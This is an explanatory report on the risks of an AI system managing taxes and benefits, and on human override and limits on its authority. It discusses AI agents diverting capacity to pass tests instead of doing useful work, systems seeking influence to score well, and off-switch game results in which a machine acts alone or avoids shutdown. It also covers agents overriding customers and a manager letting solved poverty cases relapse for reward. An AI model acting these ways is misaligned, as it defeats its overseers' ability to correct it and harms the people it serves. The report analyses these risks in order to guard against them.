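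Parson's Max would have much of an AI economic manager's authority over taxes, but Parson leaves open how people without jobs would get an income, and providing that income is the more dangerous half of the manager's work. He concludes that Max could be good or bad for people depending on details he cannot settle. He also thinks a government is very unlikely to adopt such a system outright except in a severe economic crisis. He considers another route more continuous with present trends. Private planning systems would grow until a few companies controlled much of the economy, and the state would then take the systems over, so most of the delegation would happen before any government had voted on it.

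### Delegation without a decision

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy even if no government gave it away and no AI system tried to seize it. A company that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers may do better than one that insists on human approval. Its competitors then have to copy it or lose business. Together, the companies hand much of the economy over to AI, even though each makes a reasonable decision.

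Kulveit and colleagues think economies serve people partly because people vote, boycott and strike, but more because economies depend on them. Companies need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend the money on what they want. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

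In the milder version of this future, people remain comfortable, perhaps through shares or state payments, but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the worse version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and materials, so food and housing become unaffordable even as total output keeps growing. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

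Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits with a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. In a related argument, this danger is called the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that affects many mineral-rich countries. A government that earns its money from AI gets little financial return from schools or healthcare, so it may stop paying for them.

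The history of rentier states gives this argument only mixed support. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and both had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they think they must to stay in power. Democracies also pay pensions to millions of people who have stopped working, partly because those people vote. Losing economic importance is therefore dangerous, but it need not lead to neglect while people have some other power over the government.

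Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem. People who had lost their influence over companies would depend entirely on the state, which would then have economic power over them. An AI economic manager would probably be most useful in such a society, because so many people would need payments. It would also be most dangerous there, because households without wages would have nothing to fall back on if the payments stopped.

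### Easily measured goals

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a different explanation of how people might gradually lose control. The economist Robin Hanson quotes it at length in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Christiano starts with persuading Bob to vote for Alice. A system can try many messages and keep whichever works, because the result is quick and easy to measure. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the advice was good.

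Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for improving anything measurable. Companies would increasingly raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. This is Goodhart's law across a whole society. There might be no single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Christiano also fears that some systems would come to seek influence because it helps them score well. Many automated systems could eventually fail together, leaving people unable to recover.

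An AI economic manager would face the same gap. It could measure next year's poverty rate fairly quickly, but might need twenty years to find out whether a policy had given children better lives.

Hanson replies that economists have studied this kind of problem for decades. They call someone paid to act for someone else an agent, and agents always waste or keep some of the value they produce. Hanson thinks it plausible that these losses grow roughly in line with the gains. If an adviser earns a client £100 and wastes £10, a better adviser might earn £200 and waste £20, so the client would keep £180 instead of £90. Christiano's prediction requires the waste to grow until it exceeds the gains. Hanson knows of no support for this in the research, which usually assumes perfectly rational agents and typically finds modest losses. He argues that even a twelve-year-old monarch would probably be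 better off with more capable advisers.

This is a strong reply to the idea that intelligence alone makes an agent dangerous, but it is less reassuring about a single manager of the whole economy. Hanson says agents are harder to control when, among other things, their actions are hidden, their results are unclear, they are unusual, or they can coordinate with each other. An AI economic manager would meet several of these conditions. Ministers could not easily follow its reasoning or compare it with a second manager, and recessions and harvests would obscure its results. The young monarch can ask one adviser to check another, but this is harder if one adviser keeps all the records.

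A comment on Hanson's post cites an experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), in which two early language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, acted for a customer in a simple online shopping task. Both sometimes overrode what the customer wanted. The experiment shows that AI agents can have this kind of conflict with the people they act for, but it provides little evidence about whether the losses grow as models improve.

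### Can prices keep AI agents in line?

Hanson's argument concerns one agent at a time. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which every firm has an AI agent that can divert some of its computing capacity from useful work. A software agent might use it to pass tests without writing the software its owner wants. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent divides the capacity. An agent with capacity $A$ chooses the diverted amount $b$ to maximise

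$$m\,\Pi(A-b) + \psi \log\left(1 + \frac{b}{b_0}\right).$$

The first term is the firm's profit $\Pi$ times the share $m$ it expects to keep. The second is the agent's reward from diversion, where $\psi$ sets the size of the reward and $b_0$ sets how quickly extra diversion becomes less attractive.

Firms may lose part of their profit because diversion can damage everyone, for example if agents attack shared computer systems. If total diversion is $X$, the chance of a shared loss is $q = 1 - e^{-\xi X}$, where $\xi$ measures how dangerous diversion is. If the loss occurs, a fraction $\rho$ of income survives, so the expected fraction that survives is $m = 1 - (1-\rho)q$.

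Diversion affects the agents' incentives in two opposite ways. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, which encourages agents to return to useful work. Pinter calls this price discipline. But more diversion also makes a common loss more likely. That loss would destroy profits but not the reward for passing a test, so useful work becomes less attractive by comparison.

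Pinter's first proposition is that there is exactly one outcome if the risk of a common loss is fixed. If the risk depends on diversion, there may be several. In one example, agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity, depending on what they expect the others to do. The chance of a common loss is about 14 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the last. This example assumes that the loss would destroy 99 per cent of income, so it demonstrates a possibility and is not a forecast. A single outcome is guaranteed if

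$$\frac{\xi(1-\rho)(A+b_0)}{4(1-\gamma)} < 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI increases by 1 per cent. The condition fails in the example, where the left side is about 1.7.

The second proposition concerns how much AI capacity firms install. An owner compares the cost of more capacity with the extra profit, taking wages and the common risk as given. When all firms expand, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful AI work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any owner expected. This extra diversion is a loss to society, but the higher wages are not, since workers receive them. The diversion also raises the risk of a common loss, which encourages more diversion and threatens everyone's income. Each owner ignores these effects because one firm's contribution to them is tiny.

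Private investors can therefore install more AI capacity than is good for people. In Pinter's example, installing the last unit of capacity reduces welfare by 0.200 and adds only 0.141 in benefits to society. Welfare is highest when firms install about 14 per cent less. The proposition holds in an economy with one industry if agents divert some capacity and each extra unit diverted raises risk in a way that leads to less than one further unit of diversion.

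With two industries, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose software agents divert much of their capacity and agents in a device industry divert very little. If device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws software agents back to useful work. Pinter's third proposition gives the conditions under which total diversion falls. In the numerical example, a small tax on AI capacity in software raises welfare, while the same tax on devices lowers it. A government would need to know a lot about each industry to set such taxes correctly.

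To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked four language models about 10,000 imaginary software firms. Their central answers imply that agents would divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity, that the chance of common loss would be below 1.4 per cent, and that only one outcome would be possible. These are AI models' guesses about AI, so they are weak evidence of how large the real effects would be.

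The model also offers a way to compare many separate agents with a single controller. If one controller directs the agents in a share $\alpha$ of all firms, the incentive to do useful work is multiplied by

$$1 - \ell\alpha + \alpha(1-\ell)\frac{e\,a}{\gamma},$$

where $\ell$ is the share of revenue paid in wages, $a$ is the amount of useful AI, and $e$ measures how quickly diversion reduces the share of profit that firms expect to keep. The first change weakens the incentive, because a large controller can push down wages by diverting capacity. The second strengthens it, because a large controller bears more of any common loss. Either effect can be larger.

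In the first set of answers from the language models, separate agents divert 2 per cent of capacity. With the same values, Pinter's formula implies that a single controller of every firm would divert about 45 per cent, because it gains from lower wages and the common risk is small. If its objective counted wages as well as profits, it would divert nothing. Pinter does not report these last two results, which were calculated from the formula for this report. They suggest that putting one system in charge could be much worse than competition or somewhat better, depending on whose income the system counts.

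### One objective for everyone

Mökander and Schroeder point out that someone has to write down an AI economic manager's objective, so the public can debate it. A market has no written objective, so voters who dislike its results can only argue about the many laws that shape them. A company's main aim is well known, but outsiders rarely see the targets it gives its software.

The disadvantage is that a single manager's mistakes reach everyone at once. Suppose a country has 20 regions with separate managers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of making a disastrous mistake in a given year. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one region will suffer, but when this happens, usually only one or two do. With a single national manager, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 will suffer together. The average number of people harmed is the same either way.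 But when only one region fails, the others can send help, people can move to them, and their results show that a different policy would have worked.

Competition between companies usually offers similar protection. If a supermarket raises its prices too far, customers go elsewhere, and its managers can see from the lost sales that something is wrong. This protection is weaker if most companies buy their decisions from the same AI provider. A fault in that provider's system could then affect all of them at once, as it would under a national manager, and customers would have nowhere better to go.

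## Would a human override be enough?

When a single national manager makes a mistake, correcting it depends on human override, the power of a person or institution to stop, reverse or replace the system's decisions.

Suppose an AI economic manager shortens the deadline for reporting a change of address, and 50,000 tenants lose their housing benefit. For a human override to work, someone has to notice the losses and trace them to the deadline, rather than assume that many of the tenants found work. That person needs the legal power to change the rule, and enough time to use it before landlords start evicting people. They also need a working alternative, which here means the old deadline, staff to process the late forms and money for the arrears. If each of these five conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the override would work only about 33 per cent of the time.

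Overrides also differ in how much they change. Reviewing a single decision gives one tenant the benefit back but leaves the deadline in force for the other 49,999. Suspending the policy restores the old deadline for everyone, while the manager keeps running the rest of the system. A shutdown ends the manager's control over every rate and rule, including the ones that were working well. The caseworkers and tribunals who see the harm most directly can usually review only individual decisions. Suspending a policy normally takes a minister or a court, and a shutdown might take an act of parliament.

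### The off-switch game

Legal power to override the system is not much use if the system can get around it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off.

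Suppose an AI economic manager is considering a benefit reform. It thinks the reform has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the population and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. If it acts alone, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2.$$

If it waits for a minister who always judges correctly, the minister allows a good reform and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or +6. A minister who is wrong 30 per cent of the time blocks some good reforms and allows some bad ones:

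$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times (-20) = 1.8.$$

Waiting for the minister's decision is still better than acting alone or switching off. The manager has a reason to wait even though nobody has ordered it to obey, because the minister's decision is evidence about whether the reform is good.

The general formula for this incentive is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\},$$

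where $U$ is the value of the action and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of that value. The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the better of acting alone and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative when the human judges perfectly. With a fallible human it can be, and the table shows how this depends on the manager's confidence.

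| Manager's confidence that the reform is worth +10 | Acts alone | Waits for a perfect judge | Waits for a judge who errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 6.35 |

When the manager is 95 per cent confident that a reform is good, the fallible minister would still block most bad reforms, but these are rare, so the protection adds only 0.7 to the expected value of waiting. There is also a 28.5 per cent chance that the reform is good and the minister blocks it, which lowers the expected value by 2.85. Waiting is therefore worth 2.15 less than acting alone. The manager stops deferring to this minister once its confidence passes about 82 per cent.

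The manager may also act alone because it is overconfident. If the reform really has a 60 per cent chance of success but the manager believes the chance is 95 per cent, it acts alone, and the population gets −2 on average instead of 1.8. A manager that treats its stated objective as complete has a similar problem. It may be unsure how the economy will respond, but it assumes that a minister can't teach it anything about what people want.

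Programming the manager to doubt itself more would strengthen its incentive to accept a human override, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value for the human. They also find that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, and an economic manager would have an enormous number.

Later work has weakened the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that the original treatment of fallible humans assumed a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and one particular formula for human error. It reformulates the problem so that the best action can be worked out for other kinds of belief too, such as beliefs about the two possible outcomes of the benefit reform.

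Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes a more damaging objection. A robot can learn from a shutdown order only if its model of what people might want is roughly right. Suppose programmers give the manager a list of possible goals that all combine income and employment but leave out health. If a minister then stops a reform in order to protect hospitals, the manager will treat the order as a mistake.

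The original game also assumes that the human knows the action's true value. Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They found that a machine can then do best by avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing, because the machine may have seen evidence that the human has not. An economic manager could well be in this position, since it could examine every tax return and a minister could not. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot can learn what people want only from the human's decision. They warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those, and then decide for itself.

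The game is best read as a warning about overconfidence. It does not show that a real system would accept correction, because it assumes the machine already has the same goals as people.

### How well do people review software's decisions?

The 30 per cent error rate above is invented. In practice, a reviewer's mistakes depend partly on the software, because people tend to check less carefully when a computer has already given an answer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in a 1999 experiment in which students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them of problems, and they missed about four in ten of the problems it did not flag. Students without the aid caught nearly all of them.

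In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments on government decisions in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is somewhat reassuring, though it may only mean that people defer to experts as well.

Welfare officials have sometimes deferred almost completely to software. From 2014, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100.

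Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose software had displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The workers were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They could check the score against what they knew about each family from the caller and from earlier records.

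*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that require such oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, and when they do override it, they often make the decision worse or less fair. He also argues that the policies create a false sense of security. A government can adopt a flawed algorithm because an official will check it, then blame the official when it fails. Green would require agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

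His argument is strongest when reviewers are rushed. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes him as saying that human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases. An official with 80 cases in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each.

Two studies from 2025 mostly support him. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct every error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. A benefits office that makes staff justify every override in writing could see the same effect.

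All of these people reviewed individual cases. A minister reviewing a national tax schedule would have no similar cases to learn from and might wait years to find out whether the decision was right. The AI Economist could not explain its planner's schedules in an economy of ten workers, and a minister could hardly do better with a schedule designed for millions of people.

### Australia's aged-care tool

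Since 1 November 2025, Australia has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much government-funded care older people receive at home. An assessor records a person's health and circumstances, then one algorithm sets the level of funding and another sets the person's place in the queue. The assessor cannot change either result. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the tool as a fixed set of rules, so this example shows what happens without an override but not how an optimiser would behave.

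The government removed the override on purpose. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised one. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the government decided to drop it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The health department has defended standardisation as a way to share limited funds consistently. That aim is reasonable, because two people with the same needs should not receive different help just because one had a more generous assessor.

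People made 989 requests for review under the new tool, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. Liao's breakdown lists 92 decisions that reviewers upheld and 132 that they changed or set aside, so reviewers changed or set aside 59 per cent of the decisions in those two groups. People who are happy with their result do not ask for a review, so this percentage is not the tool's error rate. But reviewers did change many results that assessors had no power to change.

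The tool repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help. In June the government created a priority route for them, which corrected the policy for the whole group. Hundreds of separate reviews might not have done that. However, people with other fast-progressing illnesses still depended on the standard rules. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes how the system gave a woman with a progressive neurological disease a wait of ten to eleven months.

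On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman recommended a law letting officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. Nobody outside the department can yet say how often the tool is wrong. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 later assessments, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and the law.

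A bill from the opposition senator Anne Ruston would let qualified assessors overturn a result, require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, with the governing Labor party voting against it. Wallace (2026) welcomed the vote in *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments*, but the bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and it does not appear to have done so. According to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a Senate committee's interim report also urges the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians can override the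 algorithms.

The government prefers a narrower remedy. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of that year. The Senate went further than the bill and backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool and replace it with one that clinicians design, according to Aged Care Insite.

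Even the full override would do little to raise the overall level of care. Under the bill, assessors could overturn a result when they think the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June. If the number of places stays the same, moving one person up the queue makes someone else wait longer.

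For now, assessors can change the tool's inputs but not its result. An assessor who is sure a result is wrong could be tempted to describe the person as slightly frailer than they are. That might help the person, but an AI economic manager that learned from such records would learn from answers that assessors had altered to get a different result.

Legal power alone does not solve this, as another Australian case shows. In 2022 parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to stop a job seeker's payments. The software kept cancelling payments automatically for over two years because nobody had updated it, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. Unlike the people who saw the problem in aged care, these officials had the power to act, but the software cancelled payments without waiting for their decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation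 in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found the cancellations unlawful and said the effect on those who lost their income was likely to be profound, "if not catastrophic".

### What European law requires

European Union law requires human involvement in some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

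The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most for taxes and benefits, because a government can write that law itself. Germany's tax code, for example, allows fully automatic tax assessments. A government cannot avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every result without looking at it, since EU guidance says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice similarly ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

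Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

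These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 therefore does not yet apply to automated benefit decisions, although Article 22 does.

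Neither article was written for a system that sets policy. Suppose an AI economic manager cuts child benefit from €250 a month to €200. A parent could ask a person to review the decision under Article 22, but the reviewer would only confirm that the correct payment is now €200. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A court might decide that cutting the rate for everyone counts as reducing benefits, although the wording seems to concern individual claims. The list does not include setting tax rates, but national constitutions probably offer more protection there, because most require parliament to approve taxes.

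### Delay and dependence

An override works best on harm that appears quickly. If a manager changes policy every year and the damage from one change takes three years to show, ministers will have to work out which of several changes caused it. A cut in support for families with babies might not show up in school results for six or seven years, and restoring the money then would be too late to help those children in their early years.

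People also come to depend on a policy once it is in place. Suppose the manager introduces a wage subsidy, employers hire 200,000 people because of it, and ministers discover four years later that it is draining money from pensions. Ending the subsidy at once would help pensioners but put many of those employees out of work. Ministers might have to phase it out over several years, while pensions continued to lose money.

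The other difficulty is dependence on the AI. If a benefits agency with 1,000 caseworkers stopped replacing the 15 per cent who leave each year, it would have about 440 after five years, and a month's work would take them more than two. The remaining staff may also be out of practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this among experienced doctors in a 2025 study of four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Within months, after they had become used to the AI, they found them in only 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

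The off-switch game leaves out dependence because it assumes that switching the robot off never causes a loss. In the earlier example, the reform might be worth +10 or −20. Suppose ministers can stop it only by shutting down the whole system. Nobody can run the old system, so millions of payments would stop, a loss of 25. A minister with perfect judgment would then let even the bad reform continue, because −20 is better than −25. Waiting for the minister yields −2 on average, the same as acting alone, so the override is worth nothing even though the minister has full legal power and never makes a mistake. If ministers could suspend only the reform, stopping it would again cause no loss and the override would be worth as much as before.

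Article 14's safe state is also hard to define for benefits. A lift can stop at the nearest floor, but stopping payments is a disaster for people who live on them. A government could instead set the system to keep paying everyone last month's amount when it is halted. That would give officials some weeks to take over, but it wouldn't help anyone the manager had already removed from the register.

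Officials would still need to know how to take over. A government could keep them in practice by having them run one region without the manager for part of each year. But in a country with 20 equal regions, one region's staff would be only a twentieth of the number needed if the manager were shut down nationwide.

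## Would limits on the system's authority help?

A human override can't help until someone notices the harm. Bounded authority sets limits in advance on what the system may change, by how much, how fast and for how long. If the law had barred the AI economic manager from changing reporting deadlines, the 50,000 tenants in the earlier example would have kept their housing benefit even if no minister had been paying attention.

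### Six possible limits

Parliament could cap income tax at 45 per cent, for example, but the manager could still take most of someone's extra pay by withdrawing benefits faster. The cap would have to cover the effective marginal rate, which counts lost benefits as well as tax. Governments run by people find such gaps too. After California's voters capped property tax in 1978, local governments came to rely more on fees and other charges.

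A government could instead make the limit part of the manager's score. In *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025), a simulated AI regulator sets taxes for firms, and its reward encourages it to stay near a baseline schedule in which fairer firms generally don't pay higher rates. Such a regulator could still leave the schedule if doing so raised the rest of its reward enough. It couldn't do this if the tax collection software rejected any rate above the maximum.

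A guaranteed minimum payment protects people more directly. Suppose every adult on the register must receive at least £150 a week. A manager whose objective leaves out claimants' living standards has a reason to cut every payment to that minimum, including the £300 that a disabled person needs. The minimum must also rise with prices, unlike South Africa's grant, which lost value to inflation. A minimum doesn't protect anyone who has dropped off the register, so the manager should have no control over who qualifies.

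Limiting the speed of change gives people time to adjust and officials time to spot damage. But a system allowed to cut benefits by 2 per cent a year could still reduce them by a third over twenty years. Limiting the speed of increases would also delay extra help when food prices jump. Parliament could allow fast increases and only slow cuts, although a fast increase can also do harm if the government cannot afford to maintain it.

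Trying a policy in one region first limits the number of people a mistake can reach. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) examine how such limits also reduce the good an AI can do, using a model in which an AI of unknown reliability advises on who should receive a medical treatment. If only 25 per cent of people need the treatment, the sensible default is to treat nobody. If the AI may then use only one piece of information, which separates 1 per cent of the population from the rest, it can cause at most 1 per cent of people to receive treatment they don't need, but it can also help at most 1 per cent. The protection is weaker when the default is less clear. If half of the population needs treatment, a false report about the 1 per cent can change the decision for the other 99 per cent.

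Regional trials also miss effects that cross regional borders. A wage subsidy might create jobs in one region by attracting employers from a neighboring one, in which case it would create far fewer jobs if every region had it. If a benefit cut drives poor people out of the trial region, that region's poverty rate falls. In the earlier poverty-target scenario, the manager tested its identity check in one region, and the test succeeded by the only measure the manager used.

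An expiry date ends a policy unless someone renews it, so a harmful rule cannot continue because nobody has acted. It also ends good policies that nobody renews. The United States expanded its child tax credit for 2021 only. Child poverty, by the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, rose from 5.2 per cent that year to 12.4 per cent in 2022, partly because the expansion had lapsed. Renewal can also become a formality. If a manager issued hundreds of rules that all expired in December, legislators might renew them in a single vote without reading them.

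Keeping statistics independent stops the manager from raising its score by changing the figures, as human governments have done. From 2007, Argentina's government interfered with the national statistics office, and for several years official inflation was around 10 per cent while private estimates were above 20. Independent statisticians can still measure the wrong thing, though, and an accurate total can hide mistakes about individuals.

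Fudenberg and Liang give an example in which 40 per cent of patients need a treatment. The AI can see a trait that separates the 40 per cent who need it from the 60 per cent who don't. It falsely reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report matches the known total, but nobody who receives the treatment needs it. An auditor who checked only that an AI manager had paid disability benefit to the right number of people would miss the same kind of error. To find it, the auditor would have to examine a random sample of people, including those the manager had refused.

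### Harm inside the limits

Suppose a manager scored on public spending obeys a tax cap, a minimum payment and a speed limit. It increases the processing time for new benefit claims from two weeks to twelve, and the law does not require back pay. With 200,000 new claims a year at £100 a week, the delay saves £200 million a year. Tax and benefit rates have not changed, and everyone whose claim the system has approved still receives at least the minimum.

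*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a small calculation to show why such limits help in some cases and not in others. The calculation has five possible outputs, each with a true value and two proxy scores. Before any optimisation, the average true value is 0.31. Under the first proxy, flexible optimisation raises it to about 0.67, but harder optimisation lowers it to 0.40. A method that can make only bounded adjustments finishes at 0.60, so the bound prevents most of the later loss. Under the second proxy, a bad output scores well and is easy to reach, so optimisation makes things worse from the start and a bound gives no inherent protection. Slow processing is similar, because the manager could do it on its first day without breaking any limit.

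Listing what the manager may change is probably safer than listing what it may not. A manager with authority over only three tax rates and the level of child benefit could not slow down claims, even if parliament had never thought to forbid it. Mökander and Schroeder's case for giving such a system few instruments supports this approach. But even a single tax rate affects health, housing and family life, so a short list cannot protect everything that the objective leaves out.

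### Penalties for side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine left unchanged every attribute its objective omits, and the objective valued everything else as people do, every rise in its score would be a real gain. But they expect it to be difficult to make a machine avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

A rougher method is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

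$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t).$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the ordinary score, $b_t$ is the baseline state, meaning what would have happened otherwise, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_t$ is from that baseline, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses how hard it is to choose $b_t$, $d$ and $\lambda$.

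Suppose policy A scores 10 and has side effects of 2, while policy B scores 12 and has side effects of 30. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, A gets 9 and B gets −3, so the manager chooses A. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, A gets 9.9 and B gets 10.5, so it chooses B despite the side effects. If $\lambda$ is 6, both totals are negative and the manager does nothing. Lindner and colleagues expect this last problem to be severe where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. This is probably true of an economy, since changing almost any tax rate alters millions of decisions.

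Doing nothing is also an unsafe baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if its driver does nothing. For a manager that issues payments every month, doing nothing could mean that nobody gets paid. If the penalty measured distance from that outcome, the manager could stop every payment without being penalised. The previous government's policy would be a better baseline, but the manager would have to estimate what the economy would have looked like under it, and that estimate would become less accurate every year.

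The baseline can also give a machine a reason to undo its good work. In one example, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. After collecting the reward, the robot puts the vase back, because in the baseline the vase breaks. A manager rewarded once for each family it lifted out of poverty might let the family become poor again. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes this incentive, but it also removes a reason to repair damage.

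These penalties rest on the assumption that people have arranged the world roughly as they like it, so large changes are usually bad. That assumption is reasonable for the furniture in someone's home but much weaker for a country with widespread poverty, where large changes are the purpose of the policy. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the penalty needs some notion of which changes are good, so the government would still have to specify much of what it had hoped to leave out.

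### Choosing at random among good policies

Quantilisation limits how hard a system optimises. The system starts with a set of actions people might ordinarily take, ranks them by its objective, and picks one at random from the top few per cent. Jessica Taylor developed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) summarises it.

Suppose officials draw up 1,000 plausible tax and benefit plans, one of which would be a disaster that the objective fails to register. If that plan has the highest score, an ordinary optimiser is certain to choose it. Picking at random from all 1,000 plans carries a 0.1 per cent risk, and picking at random from the best-scoring 100 carries a 1 per cent risk. In general, if people would take action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, a system that chooses from the top fraction $q$ takes it with probability

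$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

With $q$ at 0.1, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of choosing at random from the original plans. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely to be safe.

The risk builds up when the choice is repeated, a weakness that MIRI acknowledges. If each choice carried a 1 per cent risk of disaster, a manager that chose a new plan every month would have a 70 per cent chance of at least one disaster in ten years. Choosing once a year would reduce that to about 10 per cent, which is another argument for slow change.

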